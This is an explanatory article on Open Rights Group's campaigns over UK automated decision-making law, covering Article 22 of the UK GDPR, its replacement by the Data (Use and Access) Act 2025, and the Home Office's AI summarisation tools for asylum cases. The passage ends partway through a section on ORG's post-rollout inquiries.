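# Open Rights Group and UK campaigns on automated decision-making

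## Open Rights Group and the right it set out to defend

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British non-profit, founded in 2005, that campaigns on privacy and free speech in digital life. Much of its work concerns automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human judgement. Lenders use it to accept or refuse borrowers, and employers use it to sift job applicants. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to give people a right not to face such decisions when no human took part and the consequences were serious. The UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law, which Parliament kept from EU law after Brexit. ORG wanted Parliament to keep the right and widen it, but Parliament replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

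### Origins, money and methods

The group grew out of a panel discussion at Open Tech 2005, a technology conference. In an anniversary post on Boing Boing (2015), a co-founder recalled announcing it there with Danny O'Brien and Suw Charman and asking the audience for £5 a month. The other founders were Ian Brown, James Cronin, Cory Doctorow, Louise Ferguson, Stefan Magdalinski and Rufus Pollock. On PledgeBank, a website where people promised to do something if enough others did the same, O'Brien pledged £5 a month if 1,000 people joined him. The pledge opened on 23 July 2005 and reached its target on 29 November, after a late appeal on Boing Boing for the last 33 names, according to a pledger's account in openDemocracy.

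Open Rights Group (ORG) now gets most of its income from grants, though an old page on its wiki, Open Rights Group's *About ORG*, describes it as "still funded largely by our members". Open Rights Group's *Annual Report 1 November 2023 to the 31 December 2024* (2026) gives an income of £847,119 for those 14 months, of which £586,163 (69%) came from grants and £188,899 (22%) from supporters' donations. The accounts are unaudited, as the law allows for companies of this size. The largest funders were the Open Society Foundation (£179,770), the Oak Foundation (£144,763), Reset (£86,752) and the Paul Hamlyn Foundation (£70,923). ORG employed 11 people on average, and their salaries made up most of its spending.

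Open Rights Group calls itself the UK's largest grassroots digital rights campaigning organisation on its website. It has local groups in 11 towns and cities and an email list of over 40,000 contacts, but most of its funding comes from a handful of foundations. Jim Killock, the executive director, joined in January 2009, according to Open Rights Group's *Jim Killock*, and has led campaigns on copyright enforcement, online advertising and state surveillance.

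Much of ORG's work is lobbying on legislation. It writes briefings for MPs and peers, drafts amendments for them to table, and asks supporters to write to their representatives. It also builds coalitions, including a network of nearly 50 migrant rights organisations and a working group on data policy that it co-chaired with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. It commissions legal opinions from barristers and sometimes sues when persuasion fails. It also sends freedom of information requests to public authorities. One authority redacted its answer so badly that it confirmed how officials share data about people referred to Prevent, the counter-terrorism programme.

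### The immigration exemption case

ORG's best-documented lawsuit began in August 2018, a few months after the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force. ORG and the3million, a grassroots organisation of EU citizens living in the UK, challenged the "immigration exemption" in Schedule 2 to the Act. The exemption allowed officials to refuse people access to their own records, or to refuse to erase them, to the extent that complying would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control.

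Open Rights Group's *"Immigration exemption" ruled unlawful under GDPR* makes the practical complaint that immigration files often contain errors and that people cannot correct a file they cannot see. Evidence before the Court of Appeal in *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021) lent this some support. A 2016 review for the borders inspectorate had examined Home Office database searches that marked people as disqualified from holding a bank account, and found that 10% of the results were wrong. In the exemption's first year, the Home Office relied on it in 10,823 responses to requests for personal data, 59% of the total.

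That percentage counts responses with any information withheld, not people who received nothing. A senior Home Office official testified that caseworkers mostly blacked out small amounts of information, usually about whether a person appeared on a border watchlist. Open Rights Group's annual report does not make this distinction. It says officials rely on the exemption in 66% of cases to "deny migrants access" to their data.

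The legal argument relied on the GDPR outranking ordinary British statutes, a ranking Parliament had preserved for existing statutes after Brexit. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a state restrict data rights for important public purposes, but the legislation that does so must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on eight matters, including safeguards against abuse and the risks to the people affected. The High Court rejected the claim in October 2019, holding that the legislation did not itself have to contain all the safeguards. In May 2021 the Court of Appeal disagreed and ruled the exemption unlawful because no legislation contained the provisions that Article 23 required. The judges suspended the effect of their ruling until 31 January 2022 so that the government could amend the law.

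The government's second version required the Home Secretary to publish a policy document on how officials would use the exemption, and to "have regard" to it. ORG and the3million sued again and won in the High Court in March 2023. The government lost its appeal in the Court of Appeal, in *The3Million v SSHD* (2023). Lord Justice Singh objected that ministers were promising Parliament safeguards without telling it what they were, and putting them in a document the Home Secretary could "change at will". Ministers had also not shown Parliament their assessment of the risks. The court gave the government three months to repair the law instead of the six or so it wanted. Parliament then approved the *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* (2024), which wrote new safeguards into the Schedule itself.

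The exemption therefore survived in amended form. The judges had accepted that it served a legitimate aim, and they rejected the claimants' complaint that "effective immigration control" was too vague a phrase. ORG won binding safeguards that Parliament had approved, but this fell well short of abolition. ORG also could not simply repeat the argument against a later statute, because the ranking on which the case relied lasted only until the end of 2023, as SOAS's *Draft Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations* (2024) pointed out.

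### What counts as an automated decision

The immigration case concerned people's access to their files. Article 22 dealt with how an organisation may use a file, and in particular whether it may let software make the decision. The software might apply fixed rules, such as refusing every applicant below a certain income, or it might score a person by comparing their record with thousands of past cases. In both cases, legal responsibility lies with the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

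A solely automated decision is made without meaningful human involvement. For example, someone applies for a credit card online and is refused within seconds, without any employee looking at the application. In a partly automated decision, a person decides but relies on a score, summary or recommendation from software. For instance, a recruiter uses a program to rank 300 CVs, reads the top 20 and invites five people to interview.

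The recruiter example also shows why the boundary is hard to apply. She chose the five, but she never opened the other 280 CVs, so the ranking alone decided those applications. The legal test is meaningful human involvement, which depends on whether a person really took part in the decision or only passed on the machine's result. An organisation that wants to stay outside the rules on solely automated decisions has an obvious reason to put a member of staff somewhere in the process, so applying the test requires examining what that person does.

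Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances or health. It often informs a decision without being one. For example, a shop that predicts which customers will use a voucher is profiling them, though nobody's rights change as a result. The UK GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, the sensitive kinds of personal data that cover ethnicity, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, genetics, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone.

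### Article 22 before the 2025 reform

Under the old Article 22, a person had the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, including one based on profiling, if it had a legal effect or affected them in a similarly significant way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives two examples in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human intervention.

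The article had three exceptions. A controller could take such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it (to prevent fraud or tax evasion, for example), or if the person had given explicit consent. Where the controller relied on a contract or consent, the person could still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. Where it relied on a law, that law had to contain suitable safeguards. A controller could use special category data in these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

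Article 15 separately let people ask whether an organisation was making automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right to contest a decision would have been of little use without this information, since few people can dispute a score if they do not know what went into it.

Although the text was worded as a right, the ICO treated it as a ban with exceptions. In its guidance, the ICO tells organisations that they "must not" take these decisions unless an exception applies. Under that interpretation, the controller needed a justification before switching the system on, and the individual did not have to object first.

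The protection still had a large gap because it covered only solely automated decisions. It did not protect people whose cases an official had decided after seeing a machine's score. In *Briefing*, a paper for MPs, delli Santi (2025) argued on ORG's behalf for extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions, and noted that the ICO had recommended the same in 2021.

### Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

Delli Santi's paper also describes Article 22 as "a highly effective right" and cites court rulings from the Netherlands and the EU in support. Each ruling dealt with an argument a company might make that the article did not apply to it.

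In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers, some of them British, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged suspected fraud. It argued that humans had made the decisions because its staff reviewed the flags. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before cutting them off. The effect on the drivers was significant because losing access to the app meant losing income. The court treated the dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them.

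The appeal court ordered Ola to disclose how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in its automated decisions about drivers. The lower court had already found in 2021 that Ola's system docked drivers' pay with no human involved.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided whether to lend.

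The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It interpreted "decision" broadly, to include calculating a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. The German referring court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had produced the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 was a prohibition in principle, which people did not have to invoke themselves.

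Neither ruling binds a court in the UK. The Amsterdam judges were a foreign court applying the EU's GDPR, so a British judge could treat their reasoning as persuasive at most. The Court of Appeal explained in 2021 that EU Court of Justice case law from before the end of 2020 stayed part of UK law, but SCHUFA came three years after that cutoff. British judges may still consult later EU rulings, and Lord Justice Singh quoted one from 2022 in the second immigration judgment. But the Amsterdam and SCHUFA rulings both interpret an article that the UK has since replaced, which weakens them further as guides to British law.

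The rulings also support delli Santi's "highly effective" less strongly than they seem to. They show that judges could apply Article 22 to a decision with a token human reviewer and to one split between two companies, but not that it often changed outcomes for people in Britain. The Amsterdam appeal court largely ordered disclosure, and the EU court sent the SCHUFA case back to Germany, where a judge still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

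Three disputes followed. ORG wanted fully automated decisions to stay forbidden by default, while Conservative and then Labour ministers wanted to permit most of them with safeguards. In asylum cases, the Home Office maintains that its AI tools only assist the officials who decide, but ORG argues that an AI summary can influence a decision even when an official makes it. In policing, ORG and its allies want Parliament to ban crime-prediction systems, while the government and police forces want to keep using them.

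## Should fully automated decisions be forbidden by default?

The old Article 22 banned organisations from leaving serious decisions about people to software alone, unless an exception applied. Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has allowed most such decisions if organisations offer people certain safeguards, and the ban remains only in limited cases.

### From the 2021 consultation to the 2025 Act

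The Conservative government consulted on data reform in 2021 and then introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill). According to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account of the Lords debate by the campaign group Connected by Data, the minister Viscount Camrose said the Bill would allow "responsible automated decision-making", with human intervention for those who asked. The government abandoned the Bill shortly before the 2024 election.

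Labour published its own Bill in October 2024. In *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, ORG complained that the Bill "rehashes many of the provisions" of the previous one. That was true of automated decisions, but Labour had dropped much else. On ORG's behalf, delli Santi welcomed the removal of provisions including a narrower definition of personal data, a lower threshold for refusing people's requests, and a ministerial power to set the regulator's strategic priorities. Labour also dropped a rule that people must contact an organisation before complaining to the regulator, and a plan to abolish the Biometric and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. In *Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for peers, delli Santi called the changes "a step in the right direction".

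Labour kept the replacement of Article 22, several powers for ministers to change data protection law by regulation, and ministerial appointments to the regulator's board. It also kept a clause ending the duty on police to record why they had looked someone up in a database. The Bill became law on 19 June 2025, but most of its rules on automated decisions did not take effect until 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these rules are not retroactive, so Article 22 still governs decisions made before that date.

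### What Articles 22A to 22D allow

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A defines the decisions they cover. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. A significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect.

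Article 22B keeps the ban in two situations. The first is when a significant decision relies, even partly, on special category data. Software may make such a decision alone if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it. Without that consent, software may do so only if the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there are also reasons of substantial public interest for using the data.

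The second situation concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data. Organisations could already use data for their own legitimate interests, but they had to weigh those interests against the individual's. The 2025 Act lists purposes for which they can skip that step, including national security, detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation relying on this ground cannot leave a significant decision to software. Public authorities cannot use the ground for their official tasks at all, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025).

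For other significant decisions, a company no longer has to meet one of the old exceptions. It still needs a lawful ground for using the data, but it can now rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which were not a valid reason for fully automating a decision under Article 22.

In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The explanatory notes say that the information can come in a personal message or a general notice, if it is clear and easy to find. Article 22D gives ministers powers to adjust the scheme.

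A delivery company's software might close a driver's account after comparing GPS records, late deliveries and customer complaints, without a manager looking at the case. The driver would then lose his income.

Under Article 22, the company needed the driver's explicit consent, a law authorising the decision, or a convincing argument that automated dismissal was necessary for the contract. Without one of these, the dismissal broke data protection law even if the driver really had made every late delivery. If the company relied on consent or the contract, the driver could also demand human review and contest the decision.

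Under the new rules, the company can cite its interest in reliable deliveries, weigh that against the driver's interests and let the software decide. The driver can still demand a human reviewer, but he can no longer object solely because no exception allowed the company to dismiss him by software. Article 22C sets no deadline for the review and does not require the company to reopen his account while he waits. If the decision had also relied on a facial recognition check of who was driving, the stricter rules on biometric data would apply.

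### The police rules

Police forces follow separate rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* when they use data for law enforcement. Those rules used to forbid solely automated decisions unless the law required or authorised them. Sections 50A to 50D, which cover only decisions that harm the person, now permit them with the same four safeguards. Where a decision relies on sensitive data, the force needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision, but it does not have to meet the additional public interest test in Article 22B.

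A force can also withhold the safeguards when it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security. A human must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, "as soon as reasonably practicable". The software's decision can therefore take effect before anyone has checked it.

ORG, 24 other organisations and five academics objected to these rules in a letter to the home and technology secretaries on 21 March 2025, which Statewatch published as *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They wrote that the safeguards would be "completely disregarded" whenever a force used the exemption. That overstates the case, because section 50C allows a force to use the exemption only if a human reconsiders the decision. But their warning about secrecy is sound, because a person who does not know about a decision cannot correct a mistaken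 identity or an outdated address before the reviewer looks at the file.

The signatories also argued that restricting special category data would not prevent discrimination, since a postcode can stand in for race and an occupation for sex. They quoted the government's impact assessment, which accepted that people with protected characteristics were "more likely to face discrimination" from automated decisions because of historical bias in the data. Ministers answered that organisations must still comply with the Equality Act. The Act gives victims a legal claim, but they first have to discover the decision and show that it was discriminatory.

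### ORG's case for a ban

ORG's main argument is that a ban makes the organisation justify its system before using it. Delli Santi argues that under the new rules, the individual must instead "scrutinise, contest and assert their rights" against a system they do not control. Someone who has just lost a job or a benefit may be badly placed to do that.

ORG put this argument to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, in a joint letter of 6 December 2024. The letter (Open Rights Group, 2024) had the support of 19 organisations, including ORG, and 34 individuals, many of them academics. Its supporters accepted that AI could bring benefits but said people should not be "forced to prove their innocence when machines get it wrong".

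Their main British example was the 2020 A-level results, which an algorithm helped to set after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40% of results were lower than expected, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Peter Kyle*, a press release that misdates the episode to 2019. The signatories said students could challenge such decisions under the existing law but not under the Bill. The enacted text contradicts this. If a grade is a solely automated significant decision, Article 22C entitles the student to contest it and to obtain human intervention. If teachers' rankings of their pupils count as meaningful human involvement, the grade is not solely automated, and the old Article 22 would not have covered it either.

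The example does support a narrower argument, that Article 22C is a poor remedy when the same model has marked down thousands of people at once, because it lets each student dispute only their own grade. Students could have used Article 22 to challenge the whole grading system by arguing that no exception permitted it.

Open Rights Group made a similar mistake on its campaign page, *Hands Off Our Data*, when it told supporters that the Bill "could strip away your right to request a human review". Article 22C expressly keeps that right, and the minister had promised it when she introduced the Bill to the Lords in November 2024. But a person could still lose the right under the police exemption, or if ministers decided that a particular kind of human check was enough to exempt a decision from the rules.

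ORG had a stronger case against another government argument. According to delli Santi, the government said at a ministerial roundtable that people could still opt out of automated decisions by using Article 21, the general right to object to the use of their data. He replied that an organisation can override an objection. He overstated the burden on individuals when he said they must prove their objection should prevail. Article 21 requires them to give reasons, but the organisation must demonstrate compelling grounds for refusing. The right to object is still a weaker protection than a ban, and it does not apply when the organisation relies on a contract, as an employer or lender often will.

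ORG wanted to keep Article 22 and extend it to partly automated decisions. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar amendment in January 2025, covering "predominantly" automated decisions (Hansard, *Report (1st Day) (Continued)*, 2025). He argued that a human could take part in a decision without any real influence on it. Parliament did not adopt the change.

### The government's case for permission

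Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who introduced the Bill, argued that Article 22 was not working as intended. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024), she told peers that organisations did not know when they could use automated decisions or which safeguards applied, and that some made "hollow attempts at token human involvement" to escape the rules. A ban can therefore leave software making the decision while the organisation denies that people have any right to challenge it.

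The new law addresses this by counting only meaningful human involvement. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told peers that this would stop organisations from using a cursory check to "rubber stamp" a result. He cited the ICO's existing view that someone must actively review the decision and have the discretion to change it before it takes effect. Delli Santi's claim that the new articles offer no additional safeguard or clarity is too strong, because the word "meaningful" was new to the legislation, as was a single list of safeguards for every significant automated decision outside the police exemption. But Vallance said that the wording did not change the ICO's definition, so the law added little where organisations already followed the guidance.

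He opposed extending the rules to predominantly automated decisions because these already involved a human meaningfully. Including them, he said, could leave organisations unsure when the safeguards applied and deter them from using beneficial systems. This objection has some force because "predominantly" is hard to measure, but so is the boundary the government chose. Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, asked whether the reviewer would need the competence to understand the decision and the authority to change it. Vallance's account of the ICO guidance covered authority, but he did not say how much the reviewer had to understand.

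The regulator, the Information Commissioner, supported the government on the main change, saying that the Bill "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and protection for individuals (Maclean, Crawford and colleagues, 2025, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). The industry body techUK also backed the reform, arguing that most automated decisions are low-risk. Its examples were personalised services, faster logins and initial credit checks. The first two are weak evidence against Article 22, which never restricted decisions without a significant effect. An automatic credit refusal is a better example because it can be routine for the lender but serious for the applicant.

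The economic value of relaxing Article 22 is hard to judge from the official impact assessment's headline figure, which covers the whole Act. That assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), puts the net benefit at £10.6 billion over ten years, within a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion. Jones attributed £4.3 billion over a decade to digital identity services and more than £400 million a year to a map of underground pipes and cables, so these two measures appear to account for most of the total. The assessment does also expect lower compliance costs for firms that use AI.

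### What ministers can change by regulation

Article 22D lets the technology secretary decide which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which decisions have a "similarly significant" effect. According to the explanatory notes, the first power is meant to keep up with new technology and the second to reflect changing social expectations.

Delli Santi described these as powers to exempt automated systems from the safeguards, but the text does not directly allow that. Ministers can add safeguards, set detailed requirements for the four existing ones and specify measures that do not meet them, but they cannot amend Article 22C to remove any of the four. They also cannot use Article 22D to declare that a decision with a legal effect is insignificant.

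Ministers could reach much the same result by defining what counts as meaningful involvement. Suppose regulations stated that a clerk who spends 30 seconds approving a software recommendation is meaningfully involved. Decisions made that way would no longer be solely automated, so neither the safeguards in Article 22C nor the limits on special category data in Article 22B would apply. Ministers could also use the power to strengthen the law, by ruling that such a check does not count.

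Both Houses must approve any regulations, and Vallance told peers that ministers would have to consult the ICO first. He said ministers might use the powers to protect people, for example by setting a deadline for human intervention if organisations were responding too slowly. Delli Santi considers parliamentary approval a weak check because the Commons has not rejected such a regulation since 1979. MPs and peers can only accept or reject regulations as they stand, so they could not rewrite a poor definition.

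He also warned that the Act's ministerial powers could lead Britain to lose its "adequacy" status, the EU's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for organisations to send it there freely. He cited a New Economics Foundation estimate that losing this status would cost the UK between £1 billion and £1.6 billion. The European Commission delayed its renewal decision by six months to examine the new law. On 19 December 2025 it renewed the UK's status until 27 December 2031, finding British safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025).

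ORG's fears have therefore not come true so far, and the Commission's finding is evidence against the view that the Act as passed was incompatible with adequacy. But delli Santi mainly warned of a later challenge in the EU Court of Justice, which the renewal does not prevent. He also argued that the risk would grow if ministers used their powers to weaken protection. The Commission will review the arrangement after four years.

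### Can people enforce the safeguards?

The new system depends heavily on people knowing that software made a decision and being able to dispute it. Clement-Jones complained that the Bill did not clearly require a personalised explanation. The Act also requires organisations to make only "reasonable and proportionate" searches when someone asks for their own data. Delli Santi argued that this would reward companies whose AI systems make personal data hard to retrieve. According to the explanatory notes, the provision only writes existing case law into statute.

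The government publishes descriptions of algorithms used in the public sector, but these can reveal little. Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer, looked at two. One, for a tool that finds exporters, named the testing method but gave no results, and its link led to a page the public could not open. The other, for an object detection trial in Cambridgeshire, gave only the supplier's own test figure. Neither system was making decisions about individuals, but a person challenging a benefits or recruitment algorithm would need better information.

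If an organisation refuses to put things right, the person can complain to the ICO, but ORG says the regulator rarely enforces the law. Delli Santi cites a freedom of information response showing that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. In his summary, he writes that the ICO "acted upon only one complaint". That claim is broader, because a regulator can also settle a complaint by advising an organisation or asking it to reconsider. The figure suggests that few complainants can expect formal action, but it covers every kind of data protection complaint and does not show how people fare when they contest automated decisions.

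The Commissioner said the wider reform of the regulator would "significantly improve the ICO's ability to function effectively", in a passage Jones quoted to peers. The Act also expanded the ICO's enforcement powers and created a new complaints system from 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). The National Law Review explains that organisations must now make complaining easier, for instance with an electronic form, and acknowledge complaints within 30 days, which should help people who know they have grounds to complain.

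The ICO published its draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". This matches ORG's account of the basic change, though the Commissioner had supported the reform. The draft is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It includes sections on when a decision is "solely" automated and what counts as human intervention, since the Act gives organisations little detail on either.

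## Is a human decision-maker enough protection? AI in asylum cases

A Home Office caseworker decides each asylum claim, but AI now writes some of the text that caseworkers use to understand it. ORG argues that having a human make the decision is weak protection if the AI has left out an important fact. The Home Office answers that caseworkers must read the original evidence anyway.

### How the two tools work

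To decide a claim, a caseworker has to establish what the applicant says happened and what conditions are like in the country they fled. The Home Office has built an AI tool for each task.

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a short summary of an applicant's asylum interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers use the summaries to get to know a case or refresh their memory, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The pilot version did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because its designers wanted to keep the system simple.

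Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises Home Office country notes to answer caseworkers' questions, such as how a government treats its political opponents. Caseworkers use it before the interview and again when writing the decision. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the notes are often out of date and are themselves summaries, so APS produces "summaries of summaries". Caseworkers who read the notes directly would get the same outdated information, but APS adds another stage at which details can be lost.

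Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The Home Office uses the model through Microsoft's cloud service, not the public ChatGPT website. All asylum caseworkers have had APS since July 2025, and ACS went live on 27 April 2026.

ORG's claim that the Home Office uses the tools "in every asylum decision" goes further than the evidence. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent borders inspector, includes a survey of caseworkers that closed in August 2025. Only 38% of the 252 respondents had used APS. The figure has probably risen since, but giving every caseworker a tool does not mean they all use it in every case.

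### Why a summary matters when a human decides

Suppose an applicant says in her interview that police detained her in 2019 and again in 2023, and that an officer threatened to kill her the second time. The AI summary mentions only the 2019 detention. A caseworker who starts from the summary may assume that the danger has passed. If her lawyer later refers to the 2023 detention, the caseworker may suspect her of adding to her story. He could correct the mistake by reading the transcript carefully, but might miss it when skimming.

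A refusal would be a significant decision, but Articles 22A to 22D probably would not apply, because the caseworker weighed the claim and wrote the decision. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores is a weak comparison, because neither asylum tool scores applicants or recommends an outcome. A lawyer could argue that a caseworker who read only the summary was not meaningfully involved, though the caseworker would still have used their own judgement. ORG's proposal to cover partly automated decisions was meant for cases like this. Without it, applicants must rely on more general law, such as the duties to treat them fairly and keep their personal data accurate.

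### The Home Office's case and its 2024 pilots

The Home Office describes its approach as "human in the loop", meaning that the tools assist caseworkers and cannot decide a claim. In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer given as a Home Office minister, Norris (2026) said that caseworkers must read "all evidence and case notes" before deciding. APS users must also open the full country note. Quality reviewers check whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. Caseworkers can report AI errors to a dedicated inbox.

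The expected benefit is speed. Another ministerial answer, *Immigration* (Tapp, 2026), put the saving at up to an hour per case. Applicants also gain from a quicker decision if it is sound, and the barristers who later advised ORG accepted that efficiency was a good aim.

The one-hour figure combines results from two separate pilots in 2024. The Home Office tested ACS in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods. In the first, 60 caseworkers received summaries and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving.

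Between October and December, the Home Office compared 50 caseworkers who had APS with 30 in two other units who did not. The first group logged 270 cases and the second logged 214. APS users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the units because they were available, not because they were typical. The savings are therefore plausible but uncertain. The Home Office called for a larger evaluation after any full rollout.

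Its finding on quality is harder to rely on. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from each pilot and found that a similar proportion were satisfactory with and without the tools. The Home Office did not say how large the samples were, so it is unclear how large a fall in quality the assessors could have detected. The pilots were also too small to test for different effects on every group of applicants.

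In the ACS pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The finding that ACS did not harm decisions therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check, which the live system lacks.

ORG also often quotes the pilots' findings that 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries and 5% of APS users were not confident in its accuracy. The surveys had 26 and 39 respondents respectively, so these percentages represent about six people and two people. The more favourable finding, that 79% trusted APS to represent the country notes accurately, also comes from a small sample. These surveys recorded caseworkers' opinions of APS, and the Home Office published no measured error rate for it.

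In the newsletter article *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) sees a contradiction in the Home Office's case. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, yet ministers say caseworkers still read every document. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That does not quite follow, because people can read a long document faster once they know what it is about. But the pilot recorded how long caseworkers took, not how much of the transcript they read, so its results do not show whether they read less or just read faster.

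Work pressure makes Illingworth's concern more serious, because a caseworker who is behind on targets has a strong reason to rely on a summary, whatever the rules require. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

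The same inspection shows that decisions were often poor before ACS arrived. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office put the figure at 62%, still well below its 75% target. An occasional bad summary might therefore do less harm than the rushed work it replaces, or it might make that work worse. Finding out would require comparing decisions made with and without the unchecked summaries that caseworkers now receive.

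### The legal opinion

In March 2026, ORG published an 84-page legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. According to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), they concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful.

Much of Open Rights Group's opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, assesses the tools against the AI Playbook, the government's own guidance for departments. Under the Playbook, officials should understand an AI tool's limits, keep meaningful human control, be open about its use and check that it works. The barristers complained that the Home Office had not measured how often APS made mistakes or explained what counted as an accurate ACS summary. They also found no public evidence that the department had considered a solution without AI.

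The Playbook is not legislation, but the barristers argued that it helps to show what existing law requires when the government uses AI. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from ORG and SOAS (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and explained this by referring to the pilots. The pilots took place before the Playbook appeared in February 2025, but the Home Office introduced both tools nationally after that date, so the explanation does not cover the rollouts.

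The barristers' firmest legal conclusion was about procedural fairness, the principle that people should have a fair chance to put their case. They said applicants had a right to know that AI was used and how, and to see what it wrote about them, and that failing to tell them was "likely to be unlawful". The Home Office has a partial answer, because applicants can correct the interview transcript and the caseworker must read it. But a correct transcript does not help if the caseworker relies on a faulty summary that the applicant has never seen.

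The barristers also said the *Tameside* duty, which obliges public bodies to make reasonable enquiries before they act, required proper testing of the tools for accuracy and bias. They argued that a caseworker who relied on a faulty summary might overlook relevant evidence or make a serious mistake of fact, either of which could make the decision unlawful. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, requires a rigorous assessment when someone says they would face such treatment if returned. The barristers doubted that officials could make that assessment using unreliable summaries without safeguards.

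They argued that the Home Office would break data protection law if ACS produced inaccurate summaries of personal data, or if applicants could not obtain and correct the summaries. Officials might try to withhold a summary under the immigration exemption that ORG fought in court, but it is hard to see how releasing a summary of the applicant's own words would prejudice immigration control.

The equality argument was weaker. Public authorities must consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as race and disability. The barristers could not be satisfied that the Home Office had done so, because it had not published an equality assessment. The Home Office says it completed assessments for both tools and that they show compliance. Outsiders cannot check that claim while the assessments remain unpublished, but withholding them does not prove a breach.

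A commissioned opinion can show that experienced lawyers think a claim is worth bringing, and it can help applicants' solicitors frame one. It cannot establish that the Home Office broke the law, because the barristers were advising one side, worked from public information and did not hear the Home Office's evidence. Many of their conclusions also depend on facts that a court would have to find, such as whether a caseworker relied on a faulty summary. Alsherif and Deen obscure these limits when they say the opinion found the tools themselves "likely unlawful".

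### What ORG found after the rollout

ORG then spent six months trying to find out how the tools were performing. Between March and August 2026, the Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy and the Green MP Carla Denyer asked eleven written questions and sent two letters to ministers. ORG combined the replies with responses to freedom of information requests. Illingworth counts ten such requests, five of which officials refused because answering would cost too much.

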